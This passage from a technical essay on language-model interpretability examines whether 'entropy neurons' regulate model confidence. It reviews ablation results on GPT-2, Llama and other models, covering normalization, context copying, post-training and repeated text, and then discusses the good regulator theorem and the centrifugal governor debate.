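If entropy neurons were the main control on confidence, disabling them should reproduce most of the effect of removing normalization. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* allows a rough comparison by removing normalization from four GPT-2 models, ranging from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

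The altered GPT-2 Medium, in which ablating the entropy neurons no longer had any effect, was more confident than the original and less well calibrated. Its average entropy was about 12 percent lower, at 2.53 instead of 2.86. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.034. The original model's error was almost certainly 0.019, which makes the increase about 80 percent. The paper prints the original figure as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.

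Ablating three entropy neurons in the original GPT-2 Medium lowered entropy by just over 3 percent, only about a quarter of the drop that followed the removal of normalization. The comparison is loose on both sides. Entropy neurons as a group could account for more than a quarter, because these three are not the whole class and mean ablation keeps each neuron's average contribution. The model without normalization had also been retrained, which may have lowered its entropy by itself.

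The researchers made a more direct comparison using two versions of GPT-2 Small that had received the same retraining, one with normalization and one without. When they ablated the top three entropy neurons in the version with normalization, its average entropy matched the other version's, at about 2.785, but their average losses still differed by about 0.06, or 2 percent. The paper concludes that the overconfidence has further causes. It suggests that attention heads and MLPs may regulate uncertainty less well when the size of their inputs varies more.

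Removing normalization had a much smaller effect on confidence in GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the study. Its entropy fell from 2.396 to 2.381, while ordinary retraining alone lowered it to 2.358. Its calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025. The large effect in GPT-2 Medium is therefore a poor guide to how much other models depend on normalization for calibration.

The entropy neurons of GPT-2 XL also behaved differently, but the paper's description is ambiguous. It reports that ablating the top three caused confidence "to increase rather than decrease", although the same ablation also increased confidence in GPT-2 Medium. The intended meaning is probably that entropy rose. If so, the three neurons had on balance been making GPT-2 XL more confident, which the mechanism allows for neurons that write against an existing hidden part.

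### Do entropy neurons restrain copying?

*Context Copying Modulation* tested whether entropy neurons affect a model's answer when its input contradicts what it learned in training. A typical prompt states that Paris is the capital of Italy, then repeats the sentence without its last word, which the model fills in. "Italy" counts as copying from the context, "France" as using stored knowledge, and any other answer as "neither". The false statements use words to which the model assigned very low probability, so that it could not have learned the statements as facts.

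The researchers mean-ablated a small set of entropy neurons in each of five models and recorded how often the answer moved to a different category. In Phi-1.5, they ablated 12 of the last layer's 8,192 neurons. As a control, they ablated 100 random sets of the same size. The models always output their most probable token, so random sampling could not have caused any of the changes.

The table shows the results, with the average for the random sets in brackets. The percentages in the last two columns are out of the answers that began in the category named.

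| Model | All answers that changed category | Percentile among random sets | From "neither" to copying | From stored knowledge to copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 98 | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 92.5 | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 99 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 91 | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 99 | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

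The paper concludes that entropy neurons inhibit copying in favor of stored knowledge. In each model, ablating these neurons moved 2 to 6 percent of the answers in one category toward copying, well above the average for random sets of neurons. But in four of the five models, those answers had originally matched neither the prompt nor stored knowledge. Only Mistral-7B had a comparable shift from stored knowledge to copying. When a prompt claimed that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, ablation switched Phi-1.5's answer from English to Japanese, but only 0.4 percent of its stored-knowledge answers changed in this way. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B, ablating entropy neurons produced fewer such switches than ablating random neurons.

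The "neither" category makes this harder to interpret, because it can include answers the model learned in training. In one prompt, the false statement placed the capital of Harney County in Taiwan. Llama-3-8B answered "Burns", the actual county seat, but this counted as "neither" because the model's stored answer, recorded separately, was "Oregon". Some shifts from "neither" to copying may therefore be shifts away from stored knowledge, but the published percentages don't show how many.

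The overall effect is also small, with at most 1 percent of answers changing category in any model. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, roughly one random set of neurons in ten changed at least as many answers as the entropy neurons did, so the effect misses the usual significance threshold of one in twenty. The result for Mistral-7B, the only model with a sizable shift from stored knowledge, therefore has the weakest statistical support.

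Rescaling alone cannot explain these small changes, because it cannot change a model's top choice. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B use RMSNorm, which has no bias term that could reorder the tokens, so their changed answers must come from the neurons' direct effect on the logits. In the other three models, LayerNorm's bias may also have contributed.

The researchers also tried more extreme interventions. When they fixed the entropy neurons of Llama-3-8B at about three standard deviations above their average activation, 99.5 percent of the answers changed category. The formula for the logits suggests a reason. If a neuron adds $aw$ to the residual vector $x$, then as $a$ grows,

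$$\sqrt{d}\;\frac{W_U\,(x+aw)}{\|x+aw\|} \;\longrightarrow\; \sqrt{d}\;\frac{W_U\,w}{\|w\|}$$

An entropy neuron usually changes only confidence, but it can determine the prediction when its activation is outside the range it reaches on ordinary text. The text's contribution to the logits then vanishes, and the answer depends on small differences in how the neuron affects each token's logit. This is another reason to measure these neurons' effects near their ordinary activations.

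### Entropy neurons after post-training

Most people use models that have undergone post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Post-training often changes a model's confidence, and *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* examines whether entropy neurons are responsible.

The study compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. In each version, it took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights and selected the ten with the lowest LogitVar, which measures how unevenly a neuron affects the vocabulary. In every comparison, at least eight of the ten neurons were the same before and after post-training. For these shared neurons, a score combining output weight size with LogitVar changed on average by less than 1 percent of the typical score in four comparisons and by about 2 percent in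 the fifth. The paper concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain the change in confidence.

That conclusion is too strong, because the study compared only output weights. Post-training could change the neurons' input weights or the earlier layers, making the same neurons fire more strongly, less strongly or on different text. It could also change the length of the rest of the residual vector, which would change how much the same neuron output affects the divisor. Testing this would require running both versions of the model on the same text, comparing the neurons' activations, and ablating the neurons in each version.

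The search may also have missed some of the clearest entropy neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. It covered only the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights, and entropy neurons in the closely related Llama-3-8B can have small ones. The study still makes it unlikely that post-training creates a new set of entropy neurons among the neurons with large output weights.

### How large are the models tested?

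More recent evidence comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system supplies a model with documents to use in its answer. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *INTRYGUE*, studied six models with 4 to 13 billion parameters. In three of them, they ablated entropy neurons while the model answered questions about a passage. Ablating the 30 neurons with the lowest LogitVar consistently lowered the entropy of the answers. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect.

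This extends the finding from predicting ordinary web text to answering questions, which Stolfo and colleagues had left for future work. It is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because Kuleshova and colleagues selected the neurons by LogitVar alone and did not repeat the ablation with the divisor frozen. Some of the fall in entropy could therefore come from direct effects on the logits, as it probably does in Pythia and Gemma.

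Published ablations of entropy neurons go no higher than 13 billion parameters, and the largest model they name is Llama-3-8B. The largest model used in the frozen-divisor test is LLaMA2 7B. No published study has tested the neurons in a current frontier model. Liu and colleagues' regression on a 405-billion-parameter model shows that analyzing the weights is feasible at much larger sizes, and LogitVar and the null-space fraction require only the weights. But a search using these measures could find only candidates, which researchers would still have to ablate.

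## Do entropy neurons read the distribution they adjust?

The monitoring and calibration readings differ on whether entropy neurons respond to the model's own prediction or only to features of the text. The model's wiring rules out some possibilities, and experiments on repeated text in GPT-2 Small provide some evidence about which remaining one is true.

### What reaches an entropy neuron

An entropy neuron in the last layer cannot respond to the final distribution, because that distribution is computed only after the neuron has acted. It can respond at most to the provisional prediction $q$, which is decoded from the residual vector $x$ just before the last MLP. Let $H(q)$ be the entropy of that prediction. *TriLens* (2026) computes this kind of entropy at every layer and uses it to detect hallucinations.

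The neuron's input is $\hat{x}$, which is $x$ rescaled to a standard length, so it keeps the direction of $x$ but not its length. The final normalization also discards the length, so the provisional prediction $q$ depends only on the direction. The neuron's input therefore contains everything that determines $q$.

That does not mean the neuron can extract the entropy of $q$ with a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose a vocabulary had only two tokens, A and B, and let $g$ be A's logit minus B's. The entropy is 0.69 nats when $g$ is 0, and 0.19 nats when $g$ is either 3 or −3. A weighted sum that rises with $g$ is high when the model is confident in A and low when it is confident in B. A single neuron reading $g$ can therefore signal confidence in one of the tokens but not confidence in general.

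Two neurons in an earlier layer could solve this if one fired when $g$ was well above zero, the other fired when $g$ was well below zero, and both wrote to the same direction of the residual stream. A last-layer neuron could then read confidence from that direction. With 50,257 tokens, this would take many more neurons. Earlier layers would have to compute something like the entropy and write it to the stream as a single quantity.

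A last-layer neuron could detect one contributor to the entropy without such help. The provisional prediction is flatter when the hidden part of the residual vector makes up a larger share of its length, and a weighted sum can measure how far $\hat{x}$ extends along any one hidden direction. The neuron could therefore respond to how much earlier components had already flattened the prediction, but this measurement would not show whether the visible part favored one token or a hundred.

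The neuron also receives no input from the other neurons in its layer. The last MLP of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, which all act at once, and some of them promote or suppress particular tokens. Even a perfect readout of the provisional prediction would therefore not include the changes those neurons make.

In GPT-2, LLaMA and Gemma, a layer's attention heads write to the residual stream before the MLP reads it. In Pythia and Phi-2, the heads and the MLP read the same input and write in parallel. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that the last-layer heads of a parallel model have no attention layer or MLP after them. An entropy neuron in Pythia's last layer therefore receives only the prediction at the start of that layer, without anything the last attention layer adds.

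### What an entropy neuron's output can reach

No layer comes after the last MLP, so no attention head can carry its output to later token positions. An attention head collects from earlier positions only what was in the stream at the start of its own layer.

An entropy neuron affects later computation only through the token that the software picks from the final probabilities. If the software always picks the most probable token, the neuron usually makes no difference, because it rarely changes which token is most probable. If the software samples at random, the neuron changes how likely each token is to be picked. In the earlier example, doubling the divisor lowered token A's probability from 0.87 to 0.67. The model then receives the chosen token as input, with no record of how probable it was.

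Later positions can attend to the states that earlier layers computed at this position, which may include whatever drives the neuron, but they cannot attend to the neuron's own output. So when a user asks a model how sure it was of an answer, the reply cannot draw on what the last-layer entropy neurons did as the model wrote that answer.

Neurons one layer earlier, such as the entropy-lowering L22.2882 in GPT-2 Medium, are an exception because the last layer can respond to their output. Its attention heads can do so even at later positions.

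### Repeated text in GPT-2 Small

Stolfo and colleagues' case study of repeated text provides the most detailed evidence on what makes entropy neurons fire. Induction heads help language models continue repeated passages. If token B followed token A earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises its logit. The resulting predictions are usually confident and usually right, but they can be wrong when, for example, a story that has mentioned "Mr. Smith" goes on to mention a different "Mr."

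Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages of web text to make 200-token sequences. GPT-2 Small's average loss and entropy both fell sharply in the second half. Four of the six entropy neurons they tracked changed their average activation substantially. The entropy neurons showed some of the largest changes of all last-layer neurons, and the same was true in LLaMA2 7B.

They then capped each neuron's activation in the second half at its average from the first half. Capping neuron 11.2378 (neuron 2378 in layer 11, the last layer) had by far the largest effect and reduced the output entropy by up to 70 percent. So this neuron had been making the model much less confident in continuing the repetition. The percentage is large partly because the entropy was already low, so even a small absolute drop was a large share of it.

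Long verbatim repeats are rare in ordinary writing, so Stolfo and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 web texts in which a six-token phrase happened to appear twice. The neurons' activations changed less than in the earlier test, and capping neuron 11.2378 reduced entropy by up to 20 percent.

Not every neuron had the same effect. Capping 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly raised the entropy, so these two had been making the model a little more confident on the same text. In Pythia 410M, several token frequency neurons also became more active on repeated text, and capping three of them raised the entropy. A neuron that responds to repetition is therefore not necessarily responding to overconfidence.

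To trace the source of the signal, Stolfo and colleagues disabled induction heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token of the text. Disabling the main induction head, L5H1 (head 1 in layer 5), lowered the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Disabling either of the next two induction heads alone made little difference, but disabling all three brought the activation close to its level on unrepeated text. Disabling non-induction heads from the same layers had little effect. L5H1 had a significant effect on five of the six entropy neurons.

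Both readings can explain the drop from 9 to 4. Turning off the head removes the information that the text is repeating, but it also removes the head's push toward a particular next token, which should make the provisional prediction less sharp.

A second intervention partly separated the two. Stolfo and colleagues replaced L5H1's output at every token with its average over the repeated half of the sequences. Because this average is the same at every token, it can reflect only what the head's outputs have in common whenever text repeats, not which token the head favors at a given point or how strongly. With this constant in place, the activation of neuron 11.2378 was about 8. Disabling the head had lowered the activation by about five units, and the constant restored about four of them.

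Stolfo and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence for a generic "induction has occurred" signal. On this account, the input the neuron gets from L5H1 mostly indicates that the text is repeating. A neuron that lowers confidence in response to repetition would fit the calibration reading, because it would be responding to a property of the text rather than to the distribution it adjusts.

### Problems with the repetition-cue explanation

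The two other induction heads were still working normally when the constant replaced L5H1's output. They could have kept the provisional prediction sharp, and a neuron that responded to sharpness would then also have stayed near 8. The published results include the neurons' activations under each intervention but not the entropy of the provisional prediction, so they don't rule this out.

The results are also averages over many tokens. A generic cue could set the neuron's average activation while the sharpness of each prediction determined whether the activation was above or below that average. Replacing the head's output with a constant would leave the average almost unchanged in that case too. The monitoring interpretation is about how the neuron responds to individual predictions, so variation between tokens is more relevant to it than the average.

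When Stolfo and colleagues inserted the same constant in the first half of the sequence, where nothing had repeated yet, the entropy neurons barely responded. This fits the cue explanation less well than they expected, because the neurons' activations should have risen if the constant carried a signal that was enough to activate them. They suggest that a later layer combines the signal from induction heads with one from heads that detect duplicate tokens, and passes it on only when both are present. This would preserve the calibration reading, since the combined signal would still be a cue about the text. But the monitoring reading predicts the weak response with no extra assumption. On unrepeated text, the provisional prediction is less sharp, and a constant that favors no particular continuation would not sharpen it much, so a neuron that responds to sharpness should barely respond.

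The route from the induction heads to the neurons is consistent with either explanation. Stolfo and colleagues measured how much each earlier component's output directly raised each neuron's weighted sum on repeated text, compared with sequences whose first half they had replaced with a different passage. For five of the six neurons, the strong direct contributions came from the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 and from head L11H8, not from the induction heads. The induction heads' direct effect was often in the wrong direction. It lowered some neurons' activation, even though disabling the heads also lowered it, so components in between must reverse the effect.

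Those intermediate MLPs might simply be passing on the repetition cue. But by layer 8, the residual stream also contains the induction heads' support for particular tokens, and three layers of MLPs have thousands of neurons that could compute how unevenly that support is spread across tokens. If they do, the entropy neurons are receiving something closer to confidence than to repetition. The measurements show which components contribute, but not what they compute. The part L11H8 plays must also differ in Pythia and Phi-2, where last-layer heads cannot feed last-layer neurons.

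The sixth neuron, 11.2870, does receive a strong direct contribution from the induction heads, and its behavior is easier to explain by a textual cue. It fires strongly on the first few tokens of a repetition, then falls off, and it raises entropy while active. L5H1 increases the neuron's activation at the start of the repeated passage and suppresses it afterward. Stolfo and colleagues connect this to earlier work that found L5H1 specializes in long repetitions. One or two matching tokens, as with the second "Mr.", are weak evidence that the text will keep repeating, so higher entropy makes sense there.

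Neuron 11.2870 becomes less active as the repetition continues and the model becomes surer of it, so the neuron isn't simply responding to sharp predictions. It could still be responding to how far the model should trust a prediction based on copying, but it would show the same pattern if it responded only to the length of the match so far, which is a property of the text.

Repetition cues of some kind are probably common in language models. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found neurons that respond to repeated text in Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B. In Gemma-2B, these neurons were most common at depths that also had many induction heads, but the other two models showed no strong alignment between the neurons and the heads. The circuit in GPT-2 Small may therefore be a poor guide to where the signal comes from in other models.

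### Does hedging show that the neuron detects errors?

Stolfo and colleagues give an example outside repeated passages in which neuron 11.2378 seems to detect a mistake. At the token "Mes" in a web text, GPT-2 Small confidently predicted "otherapy", to make "Mesotherapy", but the text continued differently. The neuron was active at that point and flattened the prediction, which kept the loss from spiking.

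The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B, 31.3228, has the same hedging effect. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation, entropy fell, and the loss went down on correct predictions and up on incorrect ones.

A neuron can produce this pattern without being able to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Flattening a prediction has these two effects, as the worked example with tokens A, B and C showed, so even a neuron that fired at random would produce them. In the "Mes" example, the neuron acts before the next token arrives, so it would have fired just the same if that token had been "otherapy". If the text had used "Mesotherapy" earlier, the repetition cue alone might explain the activation.

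A better test would compare right and wrong predictions that had the same provisional entropy. If the neuron were more active on the wrong ones, its activity would reflect information about reliability that the entropy does not contain. A forecaster can be well calibrated without this sensitivity. Even then, the information could come from the text, since models make more errors on some kinds of text than on others.

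### Could earlier layers supply a confidence signal?

If entropy neurons monitor the model's prediction, some earlier part of the model must summarize the provisional prediction. Several findings make such a summary more plausible, though none directly concerns entropy neurons.

*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes an attention head in GPT-2 Small, L10H7, that does respond to the model's own prediction. When earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, L10H7 suppresses it, which reduces naive copying and improves the model's calibration. This mechanism accounts for 76.9 percent of the head's impact. If a researcher ablates an overconfident copying head upstream, L10H7 has nothing to suppress even though the text is the same, so it can't be responding only to repetition in the text.

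L10H7 is one layer before the entropy neurons, so GPT-2 Small can evidently learn components that depend on the provisional prediction. But L10H7 responds to *which* token the model is predicting. This is relatively easy to read because each token, unlike the spread of the distribution, has its own ready-made direction in the residual stream.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, saw something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model. On factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays, late MLPs tended to lower the logit of the model's top token. When the researchers took an attention layer that had been promoting that token and replaced its output with its output on a different prompt, the late MLPs lowered the logit less. The prompt had not changed, so the MLPs must have been responding to something the model had computed from it, which could be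 the prediction or just the output of that attention layer. McGrath and colleagues call these first observations "largely anecdotal".

Single neurons can also seem to track a provisional prediction. In GPT-2 Medium, Gurnee and colleagues found late neurons that suppress a class of tokens, such as years, and that fire far more often when the next token belongs to that class. They guess that such a neuron fires when a year is plausible but not certain. It could be reading the model's provisional prediction of a year, or the features of the text that led to that prediction.

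There is also evidence that models adjust confidence before the last MLP. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, decoded the residual stream after each layer while several models answered multiple-choice questions. On humanities questions, the accuracy of Phi-2, which has 32 layers, began to rise at layer 22 and leveled off at layer 26. Its calibration error rose between layers 25 and 28 as it became overconfident, then fell between layers 28 and 31 with little change in accuracy. Joshi and colleagues also found that shifting the residual stream slightly in one direction improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

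So the last MLP is only the final stage of a longer correction process, and some earlier stages might compute a confidence estimate that entropy neurons could use. The study does not show that they do. The earlier corrections could themselves rely on textual cues. A direction that improves calibration when researchers push activations along it may only change confidence, like the directions that entropy neurons write to.

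### Experiments that would separate the explanations

On ordinary text, repetition and confident prediction mostly occur together. To separate their effects on entropy neurons, an experiment would have to vary the sharpness of the provisional prediction while holding the repetition cue fixed, and vice versa.

The average-output method suggests a way to do both. Let $h_t$ be an induction head's output at token $t$ of a repeated passage, and $\bar{h}$ its average over the repeated half. A researcher could replace the head's output with

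$$h_t' = m\,\bar{h} + k\,(h_t - \bar{h})$$

With $m$ and $k$ both equal to 1, nothing changes. Setting $k$ to 0 gives the replacement that Stolfo and colleagues used. Raising $k$ above 1 amplifies the token-specific part of the output, which should sharpen the provisional prediction without changing the generic cue. Lowering $m$ toward 0 removes the generic cue and leaves the token-specific part. The researcher would keep the text the same, apply each change to all the main induction heads so that none of them could keep the prediction sharp, and record the neuron's activation and $H(q)$ at every token.

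The table shows what each explanation predicts for neuron 11.2378. The last two rows are simpler tests that change the text instead of the model's internals.

| Change | If the neuron follows a repetition cue | If it follows the provisional prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Vary $k$, so that sharpness changes but the cue does not | Activation stays about the same | Activation rises as the prediction gets sharper |
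| Vary $m$, so that the cue changes but sharpness does not | Activation falls with the cue | Activation stays about the same |
| Repeat a phrase that has had several different continuations | High activation despite a flat prediction | Low activation |
| Use a stock phrase with one likely ending and no repetition | Low activation despite a sharp prediction | High activation |

The neuron might need both, responding to sharpness only when text is repeating. It doesn't respond to the cue on unrepeated text, which is weak evidence for this. Varying $m$ and $k$ together would reveal such a combination, which varying only one could miss.

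Changing the text is easier than changing the heads' outputs, but less conclusive. A phrase with several past continuations is different text from a phrase with only one, so a neuron could respond differently to them without access to the model's prediction. Changing the heads' outputs avoids this problem, but the token-specific part of a head's output might also encode how strong the repetition is. A second method of sharpening the prediction would help, such as adding the top token's direction directly to the residual stream. If the activation rose under both methods, the most likely cause would be the sharper prediction that both produce.

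Any such change must come before layer 8 so that the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 can respond to it. Changing the stream just before the last MLP would reveal nothing new, because the neuron's response can be calculated from its input weights.

Normalization can also change the final entropy after an ablation, even if no later component responds. Rushing and Nanda found that ablating an attention head often shortens the residual vector, which lowers the final divisor and enlarges all the remaining logits. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head mattered most, the divisor fell in about 91 percent of cases when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, and in about 99 percent when they used its average output. A change in the final entropy is therefore weak evidence that entropy neurons have reacted, and researchers should measure the neurons' activations directly.

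Changes in the neuron's activation also need careful interpretation, because its input is normalized. If an intervention shortens the residual vector by 5 percent, normalization scales up the components it left unchanged by about 5 percent, including any repetition cue. A neuron that responded only to that cue would then become slightly more active. Researchers could estimate this rescaling effect by rerunning the experiment with the normalization divisor at the neuron's input frozen.

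Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, disabling one attention layer often led a later one to contribute more. The prediction might therefore stay sharp after an intervention meant to flatten it, so experimenters have to measure $H(q)$ each time and cannot infer it from $k$.

### The nearest existing test

No published study appears to have run these experiments on entropy neurons. *Context Copying Modulation*, which links the neurons to copying, does not settle why they act as they do. The closest work examines the residual stream as a whole in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B.

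G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, asked whether the model represents the entropy of its own upcoming prediction. They grouped its internal states at layer 21 (of 80) by the entropy of that prediction and averaged the states in each group. The averages formed an orderly curve, so the upcoming entropy could be read from the model's states long before the last layer.

They then tested whether the model uses this information by shifting its states toward the average for high or low entropy without changing the text. If the model relied on this representation, shifting it should have changed the output entropy by about the same amount. When they shifted it over a range of 0.93 nats, the output entropy changed by only 0.04 nats in chat conversations and 0.06 nats on web text.

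The model also represents surprise, meaning how low a probability it had assigned to the token it just read. Pushing its states toward high surprise did raise the output entropy, and pushing them toward low surprise lowered it, by roughly the amount of the push.

G. and Lindsey saw the same relationship without touching the model's internals. They kept a passage fixed, added one more token chosen from among the model's likelier or less likely continuations, and measured how the entropy of the following prediction changed. If $H$ is the entropy before the added token, $S$ the surprise of that token and $\Delta H$ the change in entropy, the results roughly fitted

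$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx \alpha\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

A token that was more surprising than expected made the next prediction less confident. The sensitivity $\alpha$ was similar for chat and web text, and before and after post-training. The constant $\beta$ was near zero on web text but strongly negative in chat, where confidence grew even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

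Given the first result, finding that the provisional entropy is readable from the stream just before the last MLP would not show that any neuron responds to it. The second result suggests that entropy neurons might respond to low recent surprise instead. The model predicts repeated text well, so a signal of low recent surprise would be present throughout the repeated half, much like the generic cue that Stolfo and colleagues propose. The experiments with $m$ and $k$ would need to take this signal into account.

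The two pushing experiments were not closely matched. G. and Lindsey changed the entropy representation in layers 4 to 20 and the surprise representation in layers 0 to 39, and they used different strengths. Any of the sixty layers after layer 20 could recompute the entropy from the prediction at that point. The weak effect therefore shows that the model makes little use of an early entropy estimate, but not whether it uses a late one.

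G. and Lindsey do not know how the surprise representation affects the output. If Llama-3.1-70B has entropy neurons, recording their activations during the same intervention would show whether they help produce the effect. Changing the entropy representation in the last few layers would show whether they also respond to it.

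## Does regulating confidence require representing it?

No experiment has yet shown whether entropy neurons respond to the model's own prediction, but one argument would answer the question without an experiment. According to a well-known theorem, every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates. Entropy neurons regulate confidence, so the network must contain a model of its own confidence.

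The theorem comes from *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, in which the cyberneticists Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that anyone who regulates a complex system needs a model of it, and that the same is true of a brain. In their view, the model need not be built deliberately and may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved", which could also describe training. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* notes that the 1970 paper has more than 1,700 citations and that people dispute whether it proves what its title claims.

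### What the good regulator theorem proves

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a system is in some state $s$, a regulator makes a response $r$, and together they produce an outcome $z = \psi(r, s)$. They define successful regulation as minimizing the entropy of the outcomes, $H(Z)$. This entropy has the same formula as output entropy, but it measures how much the outcomes vary from one occasion to the next.

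Suppose a greenhouse can be cold, mild or hot. A regulator heats it when it is cold, cools it when it is hot and otherwise does nothing. The outcome is the same every time, so its entropy, $H(Z)$, is zero. The regulator's response is a function of the greenhouse's state, $r = h(s)$. Conant and Ashby proved that the response of the simplest optimal regulator is always a function of the state of the system it regulates.

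The proof supposes, for contradiction, that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in different ways, with different outcomes. The regulator could then use one response more often and the other less often, choosing the shift that makes the more probable outcome even more probable. If two outcomes had overall probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a shift to 0.7 and 0.3 would lower the entropy from 0.67 to 0.61 nats, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and keeping only one response for each state leaves a function from states to responses.

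Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because the mapping $h$ gives its response to each state of the system. This is a very weak sense of "model". Wentworth (2021) points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator would qualify even if it merely copied the system's state or always made the same response. In a comment on the post, a reader imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that did nothing would get garbage-filled streets every time, so it would count as a good regulator with a model of the city. Another reader replied that "good" here means only that the outcomes are regular. That is a fair reading of the paper, but it makes the claim in the title less interesting.

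The proof also assumes that the regulator has direct access to the system's state. Wentworth extends the result to regulators that have to infer the state from other evidence, but shows only that they behave *as if* they had worked out the state first. They may do something quite different internally. Conant and Ashby concede that an unnecessarily complex regulator can be optimal without being a model.

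In this weak sense, an entropy neuron is a model of the normalized residual vector, but so is every other neuron in its layer, because their activations are all functions of that vector.

The theorem's standard of success does not fit entropy neurons well either. If the outcome is the model's confidence, an ideal regulator would make the model equally confident about every token, which would greatly increase the training loss. The gap between confidence and accuracy is a more sensible outcome. But the theorem covers only optimal regulators, and nobody has shown that entropy neurons make this gap as regular as possible. Even an optimal regulator could rely entirely on features of the text if those features determined the size of the gap.

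Wentworth also gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator receives some information $X$, keeps a summary $M$, and later receives more information that determines which decision it faces. It must decide optimally while storing as little information as possible, and the possible decisions must be varied enough that any difference in what $X$ implies about the system could affect the best choice. Under these conditions, $M$ must be equivalent to $P(S \mid X)$, the probabilities of the system's states given $X$.

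This result does not apply to a last-layer entropy neuron, because the neuron receives all its input at once and stores nothing for a later decision. It applies somewhat better to the states that a language model computes at earlier tokens, before later tokens determine what the model has to predict. But storing extra information in those states has no obvious drawback, and they would have to model the text, or whatever produced it, rather than the model's confidence.

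Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every good regulator but has a weaker conclusion. They consider pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is the regulator's state and $y$ its environment's. Some pairs are acceptable, such as those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees. Regulation succeeds if there is a nonempty set $R$ of acceptable pairs that the two systems never leave once they are in it. An observer can then credit a regulator in state $x$ with the belief that the environment is in one of the states

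$$B(x) = \{\,y : (x, y) \in R\,\}$$

These beliefs change consistently as the regulator acts and receives new input, because each step leads to another pair in $R$.

The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one state, so an observer can interpret it as having a single belief that never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, and stress that the observer chooses the interpretation. Unlike the doorstop's state, an entropy neuron's activation varies, but the network computes it afresh at every token, so the neuron carries no belief forward to update. An observer could still attribute beliefs to the neuron, but because the theorem allows the same for a doorstop, it gives no reason to think that the neuron monitors anything.

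### Does a steam engine's governor represent its speed?

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about the centrifugal governor, which James Watt built to keep steam engines at a steady speed. The engine turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball on the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

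Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the governor does its job without representing anything, and that minds might work in the same way. The angle of the arms rises and falls with the engine's speed, but he thought it misleading to call the angle a representation of the speed. Two equations explain everything the governor does, and neither mentions representation. One gives the acceleration of the arm angle $\theta$ when the engine's speed is $\omega$:

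$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2\cos\theta\,\sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

Here $n$ depends on the gearing, $g$ is gravity, $l$ is the length of the arms and $r$ is the friction at the hinges. The other equation describes how the angle, acting through the valve, affects the engine's speed.

William Bechtel disagreed. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, he defended the idea that parts of such systems stand in for things outside them, and he restated the case in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks* (2011). The valve has no direct access to the engine's speed, so Watt added arms that turn speed into a position that a linkage can use. The angle of the arms is therefore the *vehicle* of a representation, the speed is its *content*, and the valve is its *consumer*, the part that uses it.

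Bechtel answers the point about the equations with a calculation by Nielsen, who solved the first one for the speed:

$$\omega = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{\dfrac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} + \dfrac{g}{l}\sin\theta + r\,\dfrac{d\theta}{dt}}{\cos\theta\,\sin\theta}}$$

Van Gelder's own equation gives the engine's speed exactly from the angle of the governor's arms, its rate of change and its acceleration, so it specifies what the motion of the arms represents. The angle alone is not enough, because the arms pass through the same angle on the way up and on the way down.

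An entropy neuron's activation depends on one weighted sum of its inputs, which in general is not enough to compute the entropy of the model's provisional prediction. At best, the activation correlates with the model's confidence when the model processes ordinary text.

Bechtel's general view still makes it easy for entropy neurons to count as containing representations. On this view, a controller contains representations if its internal operations carry information that it uses to regulate something. That information may be about the regulated thing or about something external that affects that thing. An entropy neuron could therefore qualify by responding to the provisional prediction or to repetition in the text, since repetition affects the prediction. However, Bechtel adds that a controller represents the thing it regulates only if that thing at some point affects the controller.

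Tonneau suggests that van Gelder and Bechtel disagree because they have different conceptions of representation. That seems right, since they agree about how the governor works.

### Regulation without feedback

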